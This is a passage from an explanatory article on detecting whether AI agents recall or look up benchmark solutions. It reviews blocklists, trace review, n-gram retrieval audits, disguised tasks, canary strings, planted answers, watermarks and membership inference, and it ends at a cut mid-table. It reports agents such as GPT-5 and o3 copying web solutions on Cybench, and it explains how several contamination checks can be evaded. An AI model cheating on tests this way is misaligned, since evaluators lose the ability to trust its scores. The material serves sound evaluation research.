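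Many research tasks need the web, so evaluators block particular sites rather than all access. A blocklist covers only the copies its makers know about, and anyone can upload a new copy after the list is complete. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for entire benchmarks, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell only modestly and stayed far above what the agents scored without search. Most of the remaining gap between blocked search and no search is probably due to legitimate research, but some could come from copies on other sites.

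Restricting an agent to approved sources can also fail if the benchmark's questions came from those sources. Wang and colleagues found no leaked MedQA answers in runs of Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical paper database PubMed. But the leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from papers in PubMed.

Another approach is to show the agent only pages from before the benchmark's release. Han and colleagues tried this with Perplexity's date filter, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below those with unrestricted search. But the filter relies on the date recorded for each page, so undated pages may slip through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search engines' date filters are not good enough for tests in which a model forecasts events that have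 already happened. It recommends stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web from the right date. A saved copy also gives every agent the same material, though it has to be large enough for real research.

None of these barriers stops every lookup, so evaluators also review the traces afterwards. NIST gives a reviewing model the full trace and a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The model adds a separate mark if the cheating led directly to a successful solution. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution from the web, one in which o3 did, and none for the nine other models. The number of attempts varied by model, so these counts can't be compared as rates.

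For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist and a review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every trace, people checked the ones it flagged, and confirmed cases were counted as wrong. A better detector later found three more cases among the 2,500 questions, which changed the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

A reviewer who has the reference solution can more easily recognise a copied one, so NIST advises developers to distribute solutions in machine-readable form. Publishing them openly would give agents another place to find them, so NIST suggests sharing them only on request.

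### Agent2World's retrieval audit

A simpler check is to compare everything the agent retrieved with the reference solution. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents that turns a written description of an environment, such as a text game, into a program that simulates it. One of the agents searches the web for missing details. The researchers blocked some sites that held the benchmarks or related code, then checked whether the agent had still retrieved any solutions.

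Hu and colleagues checked 151 tasks for contamination. For each task, they joined all the text that the agent had retrieved, including search snippets and full pages, then split this text and the reference program into tokens at every space or line break. They counted a task as contaminated if the retrieved text and the program shared any run of 10 consecutive tokens. They found no contaminated tasks.

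In the electricity competition, the reference solution might contain these two lines:

```
adj = sales / prior
pred = 0.37 * a + 0.63 * b
```

The two lines contain 14 tokens, which form five overlapping runs of 10. If the agent opened a notebook with the same two lines, all five runs would match and the check would flag the task. But if the notebook's author had written `out` instead of `pred`, the longest shared run would be the eight tokens after that name, and the check would find nothing. Removing the spaces around the multiplication signs would also hide the match, because `0.37*a` would then count as one token instead of three. A detector such as Dolos would find the match despite either change.

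Paraphrases are even harder for the audit to detect. The winners' forum post might explain the holiday correction in plain English. An agent that read it would have the decisive idea, yet the post and the reference program might not share two tokens in a row. The same is true of a solution in another programming language. The audit is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't retrieve a reference program in its original wording, but very weak evidence that it didn't retrieve the ideas.

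Hu and colleagues regard a shared run of 10 tokens as a strong sign of near-copying, but the check can also raise false alarms. Many Python programs begin with `import numpy as np`, `import pandas as pd` and `import os`, which together make exactly 10 tokens. A person should read each match and compare the retrieved text with the agent's own program to see whether the agent used it.

The check's count of zero would be stronger evidence if Hu and colleagues had tested the check on known leaks. They could have inserted reference programs, some unchanged and some reworded, into some of the saved search results and counted how many it caught. A model judge like the one Wang and colleagues used could then search the results that the exact check did not flag for the same ideas in different words. The judge would need to be given the main idea of each solution. It would also need to be tested on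 planted paraphrases, because Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on exam answers, which are much easier to recognise than a research strategy.

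## Experiments that change the task, the tools or the number of runs

Another way to test for recall is to change the task so that memory helps less but the difficulty stays the same. If the score falls, recall probably contributed to the original score. In the electricity competition, for example, researchers could rewrite the description so that it no longer resembles the one on Kaggle. Researchers can also take away tools that are needed for new work but not for recall, and count how often the agent still succeeds.

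Hardly any change affects memory alone. A rewritten description may also be less clear, which would lower the score of an agent that remembered nothing. Researchers can correct for this by making the same change to new tasks, which the model can't have seen:

effect of recall ≈ fall in score on old tasks − fall in score on new tasks

If rewriting lowers scores by 8 points on old tasks and 3 on new ones, recall accounts for about 5 points of the drop on old tasks. The estimate depends on how well the two sets of tasks match, and most experiments so far either match them poorly or include no new tasks.

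### Rewritten competition descriptions

In 2024, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions in MLE-bench by hand. They removed each competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text that an entrant didn't need. An agent built on GPT-4o then attempted each competition ten times. It won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

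GPT-4o won so few medals that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The standard errors are 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 0.6²), or about 1.17. The 95% interval for the change is −0.1 ± 2.3 points, from a fall of 2.4 points (28% of the original score) to a gain of 2.2. The result is consistent with no recall, but also with GPT-4o winning more than a quarter of its medals because it recognised the descriptions.

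Narrowing the margin to one point would take about five times as many runs, and a single pass through the 75 competitions already uses 1,800 GPU-hours. A stronger agent would make the same number of runs more informative. At a medal rate of 60%, the margin would be roughly 4 points, which is only 7% of the score.

The disguise was also limited. Chan and colleagues describe no changes to the data files, and the file names and columns may identify a competition as reliably as its title does.

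### Disguised code

Rewording may be the weakest way to disguise a task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three stronger methods on SWE-bench Verified: renaming the project's files, classes and functions; reordering definitions within files; and rewriting the code around the bug without changing what it does.

A translation program between the agent and the real project handles the renaming. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently, so if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. When the agent runs a command, the program translates the names back so that the original code and tests still work. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if it still contained the bug and passed every test that had passed before.

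| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% under the full disguise. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger fall isn't comparable with the others. All four are small or older models, so current frontier agents may behave differently.

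Rewording lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming lowered them by 6 or more. MLE-bench changed only the descriptions, so GPT-4o's unchanged score there is weak evidence that it wasn't relying on memory.

Renaming takes away more than the memory of a fix, though. Unfamiliar names would also slow down an engineer who knew Django well but had never seen the fix. New names can also mislead, as when `QuerySet`, which hints at what the class contains, becomes `LedgerSuite`. The agents' behaviour suggests that these losses matter, since GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek spent more than 80% of their extra steps exploring the project rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

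As a control, Chen and colleagues applied the full disguise to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. By the formula above, the whole 11.2-point fall on the old tasks would then be due to familiarity. But if the score had fallen by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance variation could mask a difference that small.

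The number of steps is more informative, since it rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on the old ones. Chen and colleagues also found a larger rise in long-established, widely used projects. Familiarity with the project would explain that at least as well as memory of the fix. Testing new issues from the same projects would help separate these explanations. If the disguise hurt performance just as much on those issues, knowledge of the project would explain the fall. PatchBench's transplanted security flaws don't offer this comparison either, because the flaws changed along with the code.

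### Problems whose remembered answer is wrong

Researchers can also alter a problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Wan and Zhu did with their simulated laboratories. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) applies this to simple reasoning problems in Chinese. Slight changes to the conditions of familiar problems cut the scores of leading models by more than half, and adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt didn't fix this. The models tested are now well out of date.

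Changing a condition so that a problem has a different answer can provide clearer evidence of recall than disguising the problem. A lower score might only mean that the altered problem is harder, but a model that gives the original answer is probably drawing on the original problem. It may still have noticed the change and assumed it was a typo, which is reasonable when a problem closely resembles a famous one.

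In the electricity competition, researchers could edit the data so that holidays look like ordinary days and demand jumps on paydays instead. An agent with strategy recall might still begin with the holiday correction, although nothing in the data suggests it. A capable agent would soon drop the correction when it didn't help, so its final score might be no lower, and researchers would learn more from the order of its experiments in the trace.

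### Answers without computation

Some research results are numbers that nobody could guess. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks built from 20 published astrophysics papers. In one task, the agent counts the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the correct answer is 864,268. The agent receives the data and the paper, with the results masked, and has up to six hours to reproduce the results.

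To measure memorisation, Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models give their best guess for every task. They report the rate of correct guesses with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the rates with extended reasoning, and its last column shows those rates divided by the full scores.

| Model | Score with tools | Correct without running code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
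| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 43% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage isn't a concern, since every rate is below 9%. But complete runs with tools also scored low, and for o3 and o4-mini, guesses alone scored more than half as much as those runs.

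Fewer than half of o3's successes may have come from memory, because a model can guess some values from general knowledge of physics or from clues left in the paper, and an agent that could have guessed an answer may still have computed it. Researchers could get a cautious estimate of what the agent can compute by removing every task that a model sometimes answers without tools and scoring the rest again.

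The test also misses some recall, and Ye and colleagues warn that their rates aren't a strict upper limit on contamination. For example, an agent may remember how the original researchers cleaned their data, which could be decisive in a full run but is useless to a model that can't run code.

Ye and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, leaving the results in the papers. Some agents then scored 15 to 20 points higher or more, roughly double their usual score, because they copied the numbers, often after several failed attempts at the calculation. Copying therefore added successes on tasks the agents had been failing. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the agent could probably have solved most of the tasks whose fix it looked up. A leaked answer is likely to raise an agent's score more when the tasks are harder for that agent.

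### One response compared with a full agent run

Brilliantov and colleagues argue that if their agent's solutions on MLE-bench came largely from memory, a model should be able to write one out in a single response and score almost as well as a full agent run.

Brilliantov and colleagues compared two set-ups, each with a six-hour limit. In the first, the model received the competition description and a summary of the data, and replied with a complete program. In the second, an agent could inspect the data, write code, run it and fix it. Frontier models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better as agents, which Brilliantov and colleagues count as evidence against memorisation. However, the comparison they cite is between the best of several agent runs and a single attempt without tools, so part of the gap comes from the extra tries.

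The result is evidence against verbatim recall of whole solutions, because the prompt in the first set-up contained the original description word for word. That should help a model retrieve any winning program it has memorised.

It is much weaker evidence against strategy recall, because a model still has to turn a remembered strategy into working code. When its program crashed, the model without tools received the error message and tried again, but the exchange ended as soon as the program produced a valid submission. A program that matched the holiday dates to the wrong shops could run without an error and forecast badly. An agent might notice the poor validation score and find the mistake.

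Suppose a model always remembers the winning strategy, and implements it well enough to win a medal in 20% of single responses and 60% of agent runs. The gap is 40 percentage points, even though every solution comes from memory.

Results for the DeepSeek V4 models support this objection. The preview versions did about equally well in both set-ups. The final versions, which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, did clearly better with tools. If a small gap between the set-ups were a sign of memorisation, the preview versions would have to rely on memory far more than the final ones. The gap more likely measures how well a model uses tools, as Brilliantov and colleagues suggest when they discuss what makes agents effective.

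A more direct test of strategy recall would be to put the winners' main idea in the agent's prompt. If the hint hardly helps on old competitions but helps a lot on equally difficult new ones, the agent probably already knew the ideas that won the old competitions.

### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

Removing information from the task can also expose memory. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name but none of its code, and asked them for the exact path of a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% correct.

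Some bug reports reveal the path, so Liang and colleagues also calculated the results after excluding reports that contained a path or an import statement. They compared SWE-bench Verified with other tasks from the full SWE-bench, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

| Tasks, excluding reports that contain paths | Range for ten models | o3 |
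|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 50–70% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 50–65% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 31–50% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 31–47% | 47% |

A model can sometimes name the right file without seeing the code or remembering the task, because large projects tend to have predictable layouts and the name of a faulty class often suggests its file. Even on tasks from other projects, o3 was right almost half the time. It scored 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on newer issues from the same projects, and that gap is better evidence of memory than its 70% accuracy on the benchmark.

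Liang and colleagues interpret these results as memorisation of both particular tasks and the projects in SWE-bench. Memorisation of the projects is doubtful, because models score about the same on newer issues from those projects as on issues from other popular projects. If they knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well, they should score higher on the newer issues too. The age of the task seems to matter more than the project.

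Selection doesn't explain much of the difference either. Reviewers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, but the models did almost as well on SWE-bench tasks outside that selection. Changes in the projects might explain more. Developers move and rename files, so a model that learned Django's layout during training could give the right path for an old issue and an outdated one for a new issue, without remembering either fix. Restricting the comparison to files whose paths haven't changed would test this.

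Even if an agent really remembers the faulty file's path, its score may not rise by much, because an agent with access to the project can search for the file. The agent in Chen and colleagues' Django example did so, though it took many extra steps.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes. The models had to rewrite them from the bug report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. For Claude Opus 4, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the developers' fixed code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues. Because developers usually leave most of a function unchanged when they fix it, Liang and colleagues also compared the answers with the faulty versions. On the old tasks, they were at most a few percentage points closer to the fixed code than to the faulty code. The models seem to have remembered a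 good deal of the projects' code, but much less that was specific to the fixes.

Chen and colleagues questioned newer models about SWE-bench Verified in a similar way. Human experts revealed each bug report piece by piece and noted any specific detail that a model produced before they revealed it. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed what they considered clear evidence of leakage. That figure is probably too high, because naming an affected file counted as evidence, and the models Liang and colleagues tested could often name such files for unfamiliar tasks. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models produced part of the patch or the tests, which is much harder to guess.

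### Repeated runs in separate sessions

An agent that solves the same problem several times usually writes somewhat different code each time. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, treats a lack of variation as a sign of recall. The model attempts a task in several separate sessions, with no record of its earlier answers. Song then calculates a contamination score:

score = 0.5G + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.2(1 − S)

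G is the answers' average similarity to the gold patch, from 0 to 1. D is their diversity, one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. S is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, given only the bug report. It ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next token, but its answers can still vary a little because of small differences in how the hardware runs.

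| Task | Song's reason for choosing it | D | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django 11451 | Suspected recall | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Django 11099 | Suspected recall | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.956 |
| Astropy 7606 | Faulty tests | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.641 |
| pytest 7571 | Control | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.529 |
| Astropy 13236 | Suspected recall | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.509 |
| xarray 3151 | Control | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.457 |
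| Django 10097 | Faulty tests | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.429 |
| scikit-learn 14894 | Control | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| Matplotlib 20488 | Faulty tests | 0.557 | 0.093 | 0.368 |

Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions, with a p-value of about 0.012. But he used the scores to assign tasks to the two groups, so the groups were bound to differ in score. He moved Astropy 13236 from suspect to genuine because its score was low, and he moved Astropy 7606 the other way. When the original three suspects are compared with the other six tasks, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.048, and the separation is no longer perfect.

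The formula also weights consistency heavily. Five identical answers add 0.5 to the score regardless of their similarity to the gold patch, so a similarity of only 0.2 brings the score to 0.6. Five of the six tasks that Song classed as genuine had a similarity above 0.2. The formula would have flagged all five if the model had given the same answer every time.

Easy tasks could therefore look like recalled ones. If a bug has one obvious fix, a capable model will write it every time, and the developers probably wrote it too. The experiment can't rule this out, because it included no easy tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen. As controls, Song chose tasks that most systems on public leaderboards fail. In separate tests with the project's code installed, the model's patches for the two Django tasks suspected of recall passed in all ten runs, and its patches for the other seven tasks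 never passed. The Django answers were also short, averaging 154 and 256 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for each task with varied answers.

Django 11099 may be one of these easy tasks. It concerns the username rule that Gemini recited in OpenAI's audit, and the bug report may already contain the corrected rule. If it does, a model with no memory of the fix would copy the same rule into every answer.

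Song notes that the patches for the two Django suspects fitted code the model hadn't seen. Since a patch normally quotes some unchanged lines around each edit, the model must have known those lines from its training data or from the bug report. But those lines were in the code before the fix, so they don't show that the model remembered the fix. The patches for Astropy 13236 also fitted in all five runs, although they varied and failed the tests.

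A better control would be a set of short, obvious fixes that developers published after the model's training. Suppose identical answers appear on 90% of recalled tasks, 2% of hard unseen tasks and 40% of easy unseen ones. The likelihood ratio for recall is then 45 on hard tasks but only 2.25 on easy ones. Identical answers on a hard task would therefore be strong evidence of recall, especially if they shared arbitrary details with the gold patch.

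Varied answers across runs are weaker evidence of new work than matching answers are of recall. A model that remembers only the idea behind a fix has to write new code on each run, and that code can vary as much as code for an idea it has just worked out.

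## Canary strings and other marks planted in published material

The methods described so far don't require preparing the material in advance. A benchmark's makers can also plant a mark in their files before publishing them, and check later whether a model has learned it. The simplest mark is a canary string, a sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else.

### Filtering and detection

Canary strings for language models began with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022. Its makers put a long hexadecimal identifier in the task files and intended discussions of the benchmark to include it also. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in a longer one of their own, so that a filter for the original would catch their files too.

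Developers can search their training data for a canary string and drop every document that contains it. If they don't, anyone can later test whether the model was trained on the string by asking the model to complete it. The BIG-bench identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly trained on text that contained it.

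Filtering and detection can both fail. Filtering works only if developers look for the string and every copy of the task includes it. If someone pastes the task into a web page without the string, the filter will miss that copy. Detection requires somebody to run the test, and the model must have memorised the string, which is less likely if the string was rare in the training data.

Successful filtering also makes the detection test less informative. A model whose developer removed every marked document can't complete the string, even if it trained on hundreds of unmarked copies.

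### Models that reproduced the BIG-bench canary

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce the BIG-bench canary. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could also reproduce it.

OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it stopped using the benchmark to test the model. A test quoted in jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) found that GPT-4-base, the version before chat training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. The model knew the canary but did not show this kind of recall for the other 15 tasks.

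Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case because Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it filtered out documents containing the BIG-bench canary. It also filtered on a canary from the Alignment Research Center, and sometimes dropped a whole collection of related documents when one of them contained a canary. This helps when only the front page of a code repository has the string. Nobody outside the company can tell how the BIG-bench string got through. An exact search would miss a page that split the string across two lines, and Anthropic reports that some evaluation documents got past its filters because of unusual formatting.

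### What developers filter

Anthropic used two other filters for Opus 4.5. One removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The other split documents and benchmarks into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removed any document that shared more than 40% of them with a benchmark.

Even so, Anthropic found reworded questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, in the remaining data, along with official solutions and model-written answers. In one published example, Opus 4.5 made a mistake near the end of its calculation and then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. It asked benchmark writers to attach canaries to their benchmarks, and benchmark users to attach canaries to the models' responses.

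Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 describe more briefly how the company filters training data, and list deduplication and classification among the methods. For some tests of Opus 5, Anthropic used tasks written from scratch or taken from very recent papers, so those tests depend less on filtering.

Google doesn't filter on canaries, as Dave Orr confirmed in the discussion that led to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. It searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. The post calls this method weaker, because Google can't search for a benchmark it hasn't thought of. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger, because it also catches questions that people have copied without the canary.

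The reply's writer would prefer to use both filters, which makes sense because each catches documents that the other misses. For recall in research tasks, though, searching for questions has an important gap, because a forum post may explain a winning method without ever quoting the task.

### What a completed canary shows

A model that completes a canary was trained on at least one document that contained it. For BIG-bench, that document could have been a task file, another benchmark's files or a blog post about AI testing. Because the completion doesn't show which, it is weak evidence that the model was trained on any particular solution, and weaker still that an agent used one.

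The placement of a canary string also affects what a benchmark's makers can infer from it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate when they act, uses the same string in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the makers infer that the unpublished items leaked. But most developers train on large crawls of the web and could have picked up the public copy. A second string, used only on the unpublished items, would distinguish a leak from exposure to the public copy.

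*AgentFairBench* is unusually clear about what counts as a reproduction. Its detector searches an agent's trace for the exact string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for near matches, in case the model has changed or dropped a character. It slides a window along the text and calculates

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string)

The canary has 28 characters, but the first 22 are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that reproduced those 22 and got the other six wrong would still score at least 1 − 6/28, or 79%. The threshold has to be well above 79%, or the detector would flag models that have learned only the benchmark's name. A longer random part would avoid the problem. The makers also have to keep the string out of anything the agent reads during the run, since the agent could copy it from there.

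A model's failure to complete a canary string is only weak evidence that it didn't train on the benchmark's solutions. Suppose half of the models that trained on the solutions saw only unmarked copies, and 40% of the rest can complete the string. Then 80% of the exposed models fail the test, along with all of the unexposed ones. If the probability of exposure was 50% before the test, a failure lowers it only to about 44%.

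### Solutions that never carried the mark

Canaries are especially weak for research tasks because most of the solutions are older than the benchmark. Suppose researchers turn the electricity competition into a test for agents and put a canary in the description, the grading program and their own reference solution. The canary won't be in the winners' notebook, which has been on Kaggle for years, or in the versions other entrants copied and adapted. It also won't be in the forum post and later paper where the winners explained the holiday correction.

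A developer could remove every file that contains the canary string and still train on unmarked copies of the same material. The model would then be unable to reproduce the string but would have memorized the holiday correction. Another model might reproduce the string after training on only the benchmark's front page, without having been trained on the solution.

After its audit of the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended password protection for published datasets and "strict adherence to canary strings" when developers filter training data. Both measures would keep copies of the benchmark out of training data, but the fixes that solve its tasks are also in the open-source projects' public code. A developer who wants a model that can program has good reason to train on that code.

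Canaries are more useful for material that exists only because of the benchmark, such as new reference solutions, rewritten descriptions and the traces of agents that attempt the tasks, because publishers can mark it from the start. A successful trace is a complete worked solution, and thousands may appear online after a popular benchmark comes out.

### Planted answers

Developers can strip canary strings from their data and keep the questions. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a mark that is harder to remove because it consists of questions that look like ordinary test questions. They add short trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some multiple-choice questions. For each phrase, they choose an answer at random and publish it as the correct one for every question with that phrase. A model that trains on the published file may learn to give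 that answer whenever the phrase appears.

To test a model, the benchmark's makers find its most common answer to the questions with each phrase. They count a phrase as a match if that answer is the planted one, then compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

Suppose there are eight phrases, and the makers drew each planted answer at random from four options. A model that never saw the file has some favourite answer for each phrase, and the makers' draw hits that favourite with probability 1/4. The draws are independent, so the probability that all eight match is

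(1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536 ≈ 0.000015

or about 15 in a million. This holds even for a model that always chooses C when unsure, because the randomness comes from the makers' draw and not from the model. With B phrases and K options, the probability of at least t matches is

P = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose which i phrases match.

| Matches out of 8 | Chance with 4 options | Chance with 10 options |
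|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 0.0015% | 0.000001% |
| At least 7 | 0.038% | 0.000073% |
| At least 6 | 0.42% | 0.0023% |
| At least 4 | 11% | 0.50% |

The makers can set the threshold according to how many models they test. If they require eight matches, with four options each, and test 1,000 clean models, the chance of wrongly accusing any of them is at most 1.5%.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of each dataset with planted questions and trained the models on the result for one pass. On part of MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, this kind of training raised Llama 2's accuracy from 16.1% to 47.5%. With eight phrases, each of the five trained models matched at least seven on MMLU-Pro and all eight on another multiple-choice test. No untrained model matched more than one.

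The method worked less well on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, where the planted "answer" was one of ten ways to begin a reply. Four of the trained models matched all eight phrases, but Llama 2 matched only four. Cheng and colleagues put the probability of that result in a clean model at 5.02%, but their formula gives 0.50%.

The calculation limits false alarms but not missed cases, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In their main experiments, the models trained only on the test file. In a frontier model's training data, the file would appear once or a few times among trillions of other tokens, and Singh's *LeakScale* results suggest the model might not learn the planted answers at all. Also, no one can add planted answers to a benchmark that is already public.

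### Watermarked questions

A watermark spreads the mark across the wording of a whole benchmark. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rewords each question before publication. For each new token, a secret key and the preceding words determine which candidates are "green" and which are "red", and the program raises the scores of the green ones so the model chooses them more often. A model that trains on many such questions may learn a slight preference for green tokens after the same preceding words, and a statistical test can check for that preference.

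In one school science question, the share of green tokens was 47% without a watermark and rose to 55%, 63% and 73% as the watermark became stronger. Even the weakest watermark changed the question's meaning. The original is about what influences an object's acceleration besides its mass, while the reworded version is about "the rate at which its acceleration changes over time", which is a different quantity. The paper still concludes that the rewording didn't affect the question's quality. Someone would need to check each reworded question before publication, and this is more work for research tasks because a small change of wording can change what the agent has to do.

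A weak mark is also easy to miss. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested this method on a model trained on two billion tokens, which included each benchmark question four times. With a mark of moderate strength, the test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, so it found no convincing sign of contamination. The method also requires the rewording model and the suspect model to split text into tokens the same way, which rules out many comparisons between developers.

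STAMP's own method is to publish one reworded version, keep others private and check whether the published one is more predictable to the model. It did detect the contamination in the same experiment. The check requires the model's probability for each token, as do several tests that need no planted mark.

### Copyright traps

Writers who want to know whether a developer trained on their work can hide invented passages in it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted such passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch. They chose this size because such a model memorises little of its training data by default.

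For long traps that occurred many times, the test had an AUC of 0.75. Given a random trap from the training data and a random unused trap, it ranks the one from the training data higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single trap is therefore much weaker evidence than eight planted answers that all match.

Unused traps also make it possible to calculate a false-alarm rate. Suppose a writer generates 100 passages in the same way, publishes one at random and keeps the other 99 private. If a model has seen none of them, there is a 1% chance that the published passage will be the one it predicts best.

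Repeating a trap makes it easier for a model to learn, but developers routinely delete duplicated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using slightly different versions of each trap, which exact deduplication would leave in place. Web publishers can also hide traps from human readers but leave them visible to crawlers. A developer who knows about the traps could still remove them, and a filter for low-quality text might too.

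### Random choices in reference solutions

The reasoning behind planted answers could also apply to agents' code. Suppose a benchmark's makers publish reference solutions to eight tasks. Each solution contains a setting, such as the seed for a random number generator, for which four values work equally well, and the makers choose one at random. If an agent's programs later match the published values in all eight tasks, the probability of this happening by chance is again 15 in a million. If only five of the programs contain the setting and all five match, the probability is about 0.1%.

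Matches like these would be more informative than a completed canary, because they would appear in the agent's ordinary work. If the trace ruled out run-time lookup, they would show that the agent's code drew on the reference solutions. But an agent that recalled only the strategy would choose its own settings. The makers also can't plant marks in notebooks and papers that other people have already published.

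## Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data from how well the model predicts it. Researchers can use it on text that nobody can mark, such as a forum post that has been online for years. Training raises the probability that a model gives to each token of its training text, so a post the model was trained on should be slightly more predictable than a similar post it wasn't trained on.

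### The guessing game

Privacy researchers describe membership inference as a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose either a member, which is a document from the model's training data, or a non-member, which is a similar document that was not in that data. The player uses the model to compute the probability of each token in the document and combines these probabilities into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the player guesses "member". Researchers call such methods attacks because they can reveal that a model was trained on somebody's private data.

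Average accuracy is a poor way to compare attacks. Suppose attack A flags 10% of members and no non-members, while attack B flags 60% of members and 45% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, A is right 55% of the time and B 57.5%. But a flag from A is close to proof of membership, while a flag from B hardly changes the odds because its likelihood ratio is only 1.33.

Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate at a low level, often 1%, and report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack flags. Most also report the AUC, the ranking measure used for copyright traps, but an attack can have a fairly good AUC and still flag very few members at a low false-positive rate.

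### Loss, reference models and Min-K% Prob

The simplest score is the loss, the average surprise of a text's N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

A low loss suggests a member, but it may also mean that the text is easy to predict. An attack with a reference model corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a second model, ideally one that trained on similar data without the text:

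reference score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

Training a second model is expensive. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a score that needs only the tested model. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their Min-K% Prob keeps the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

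Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it), summed over the E least probable tokens

A value closer to zero suggests that the text is a member of the training data. Suppose the winners' post in the electricity competition contains the words "Compare holidays with last year", and each word is one token. The table gives invented probabilities for these tokens, with natural logarithms in brackets.

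| Token | Tested model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
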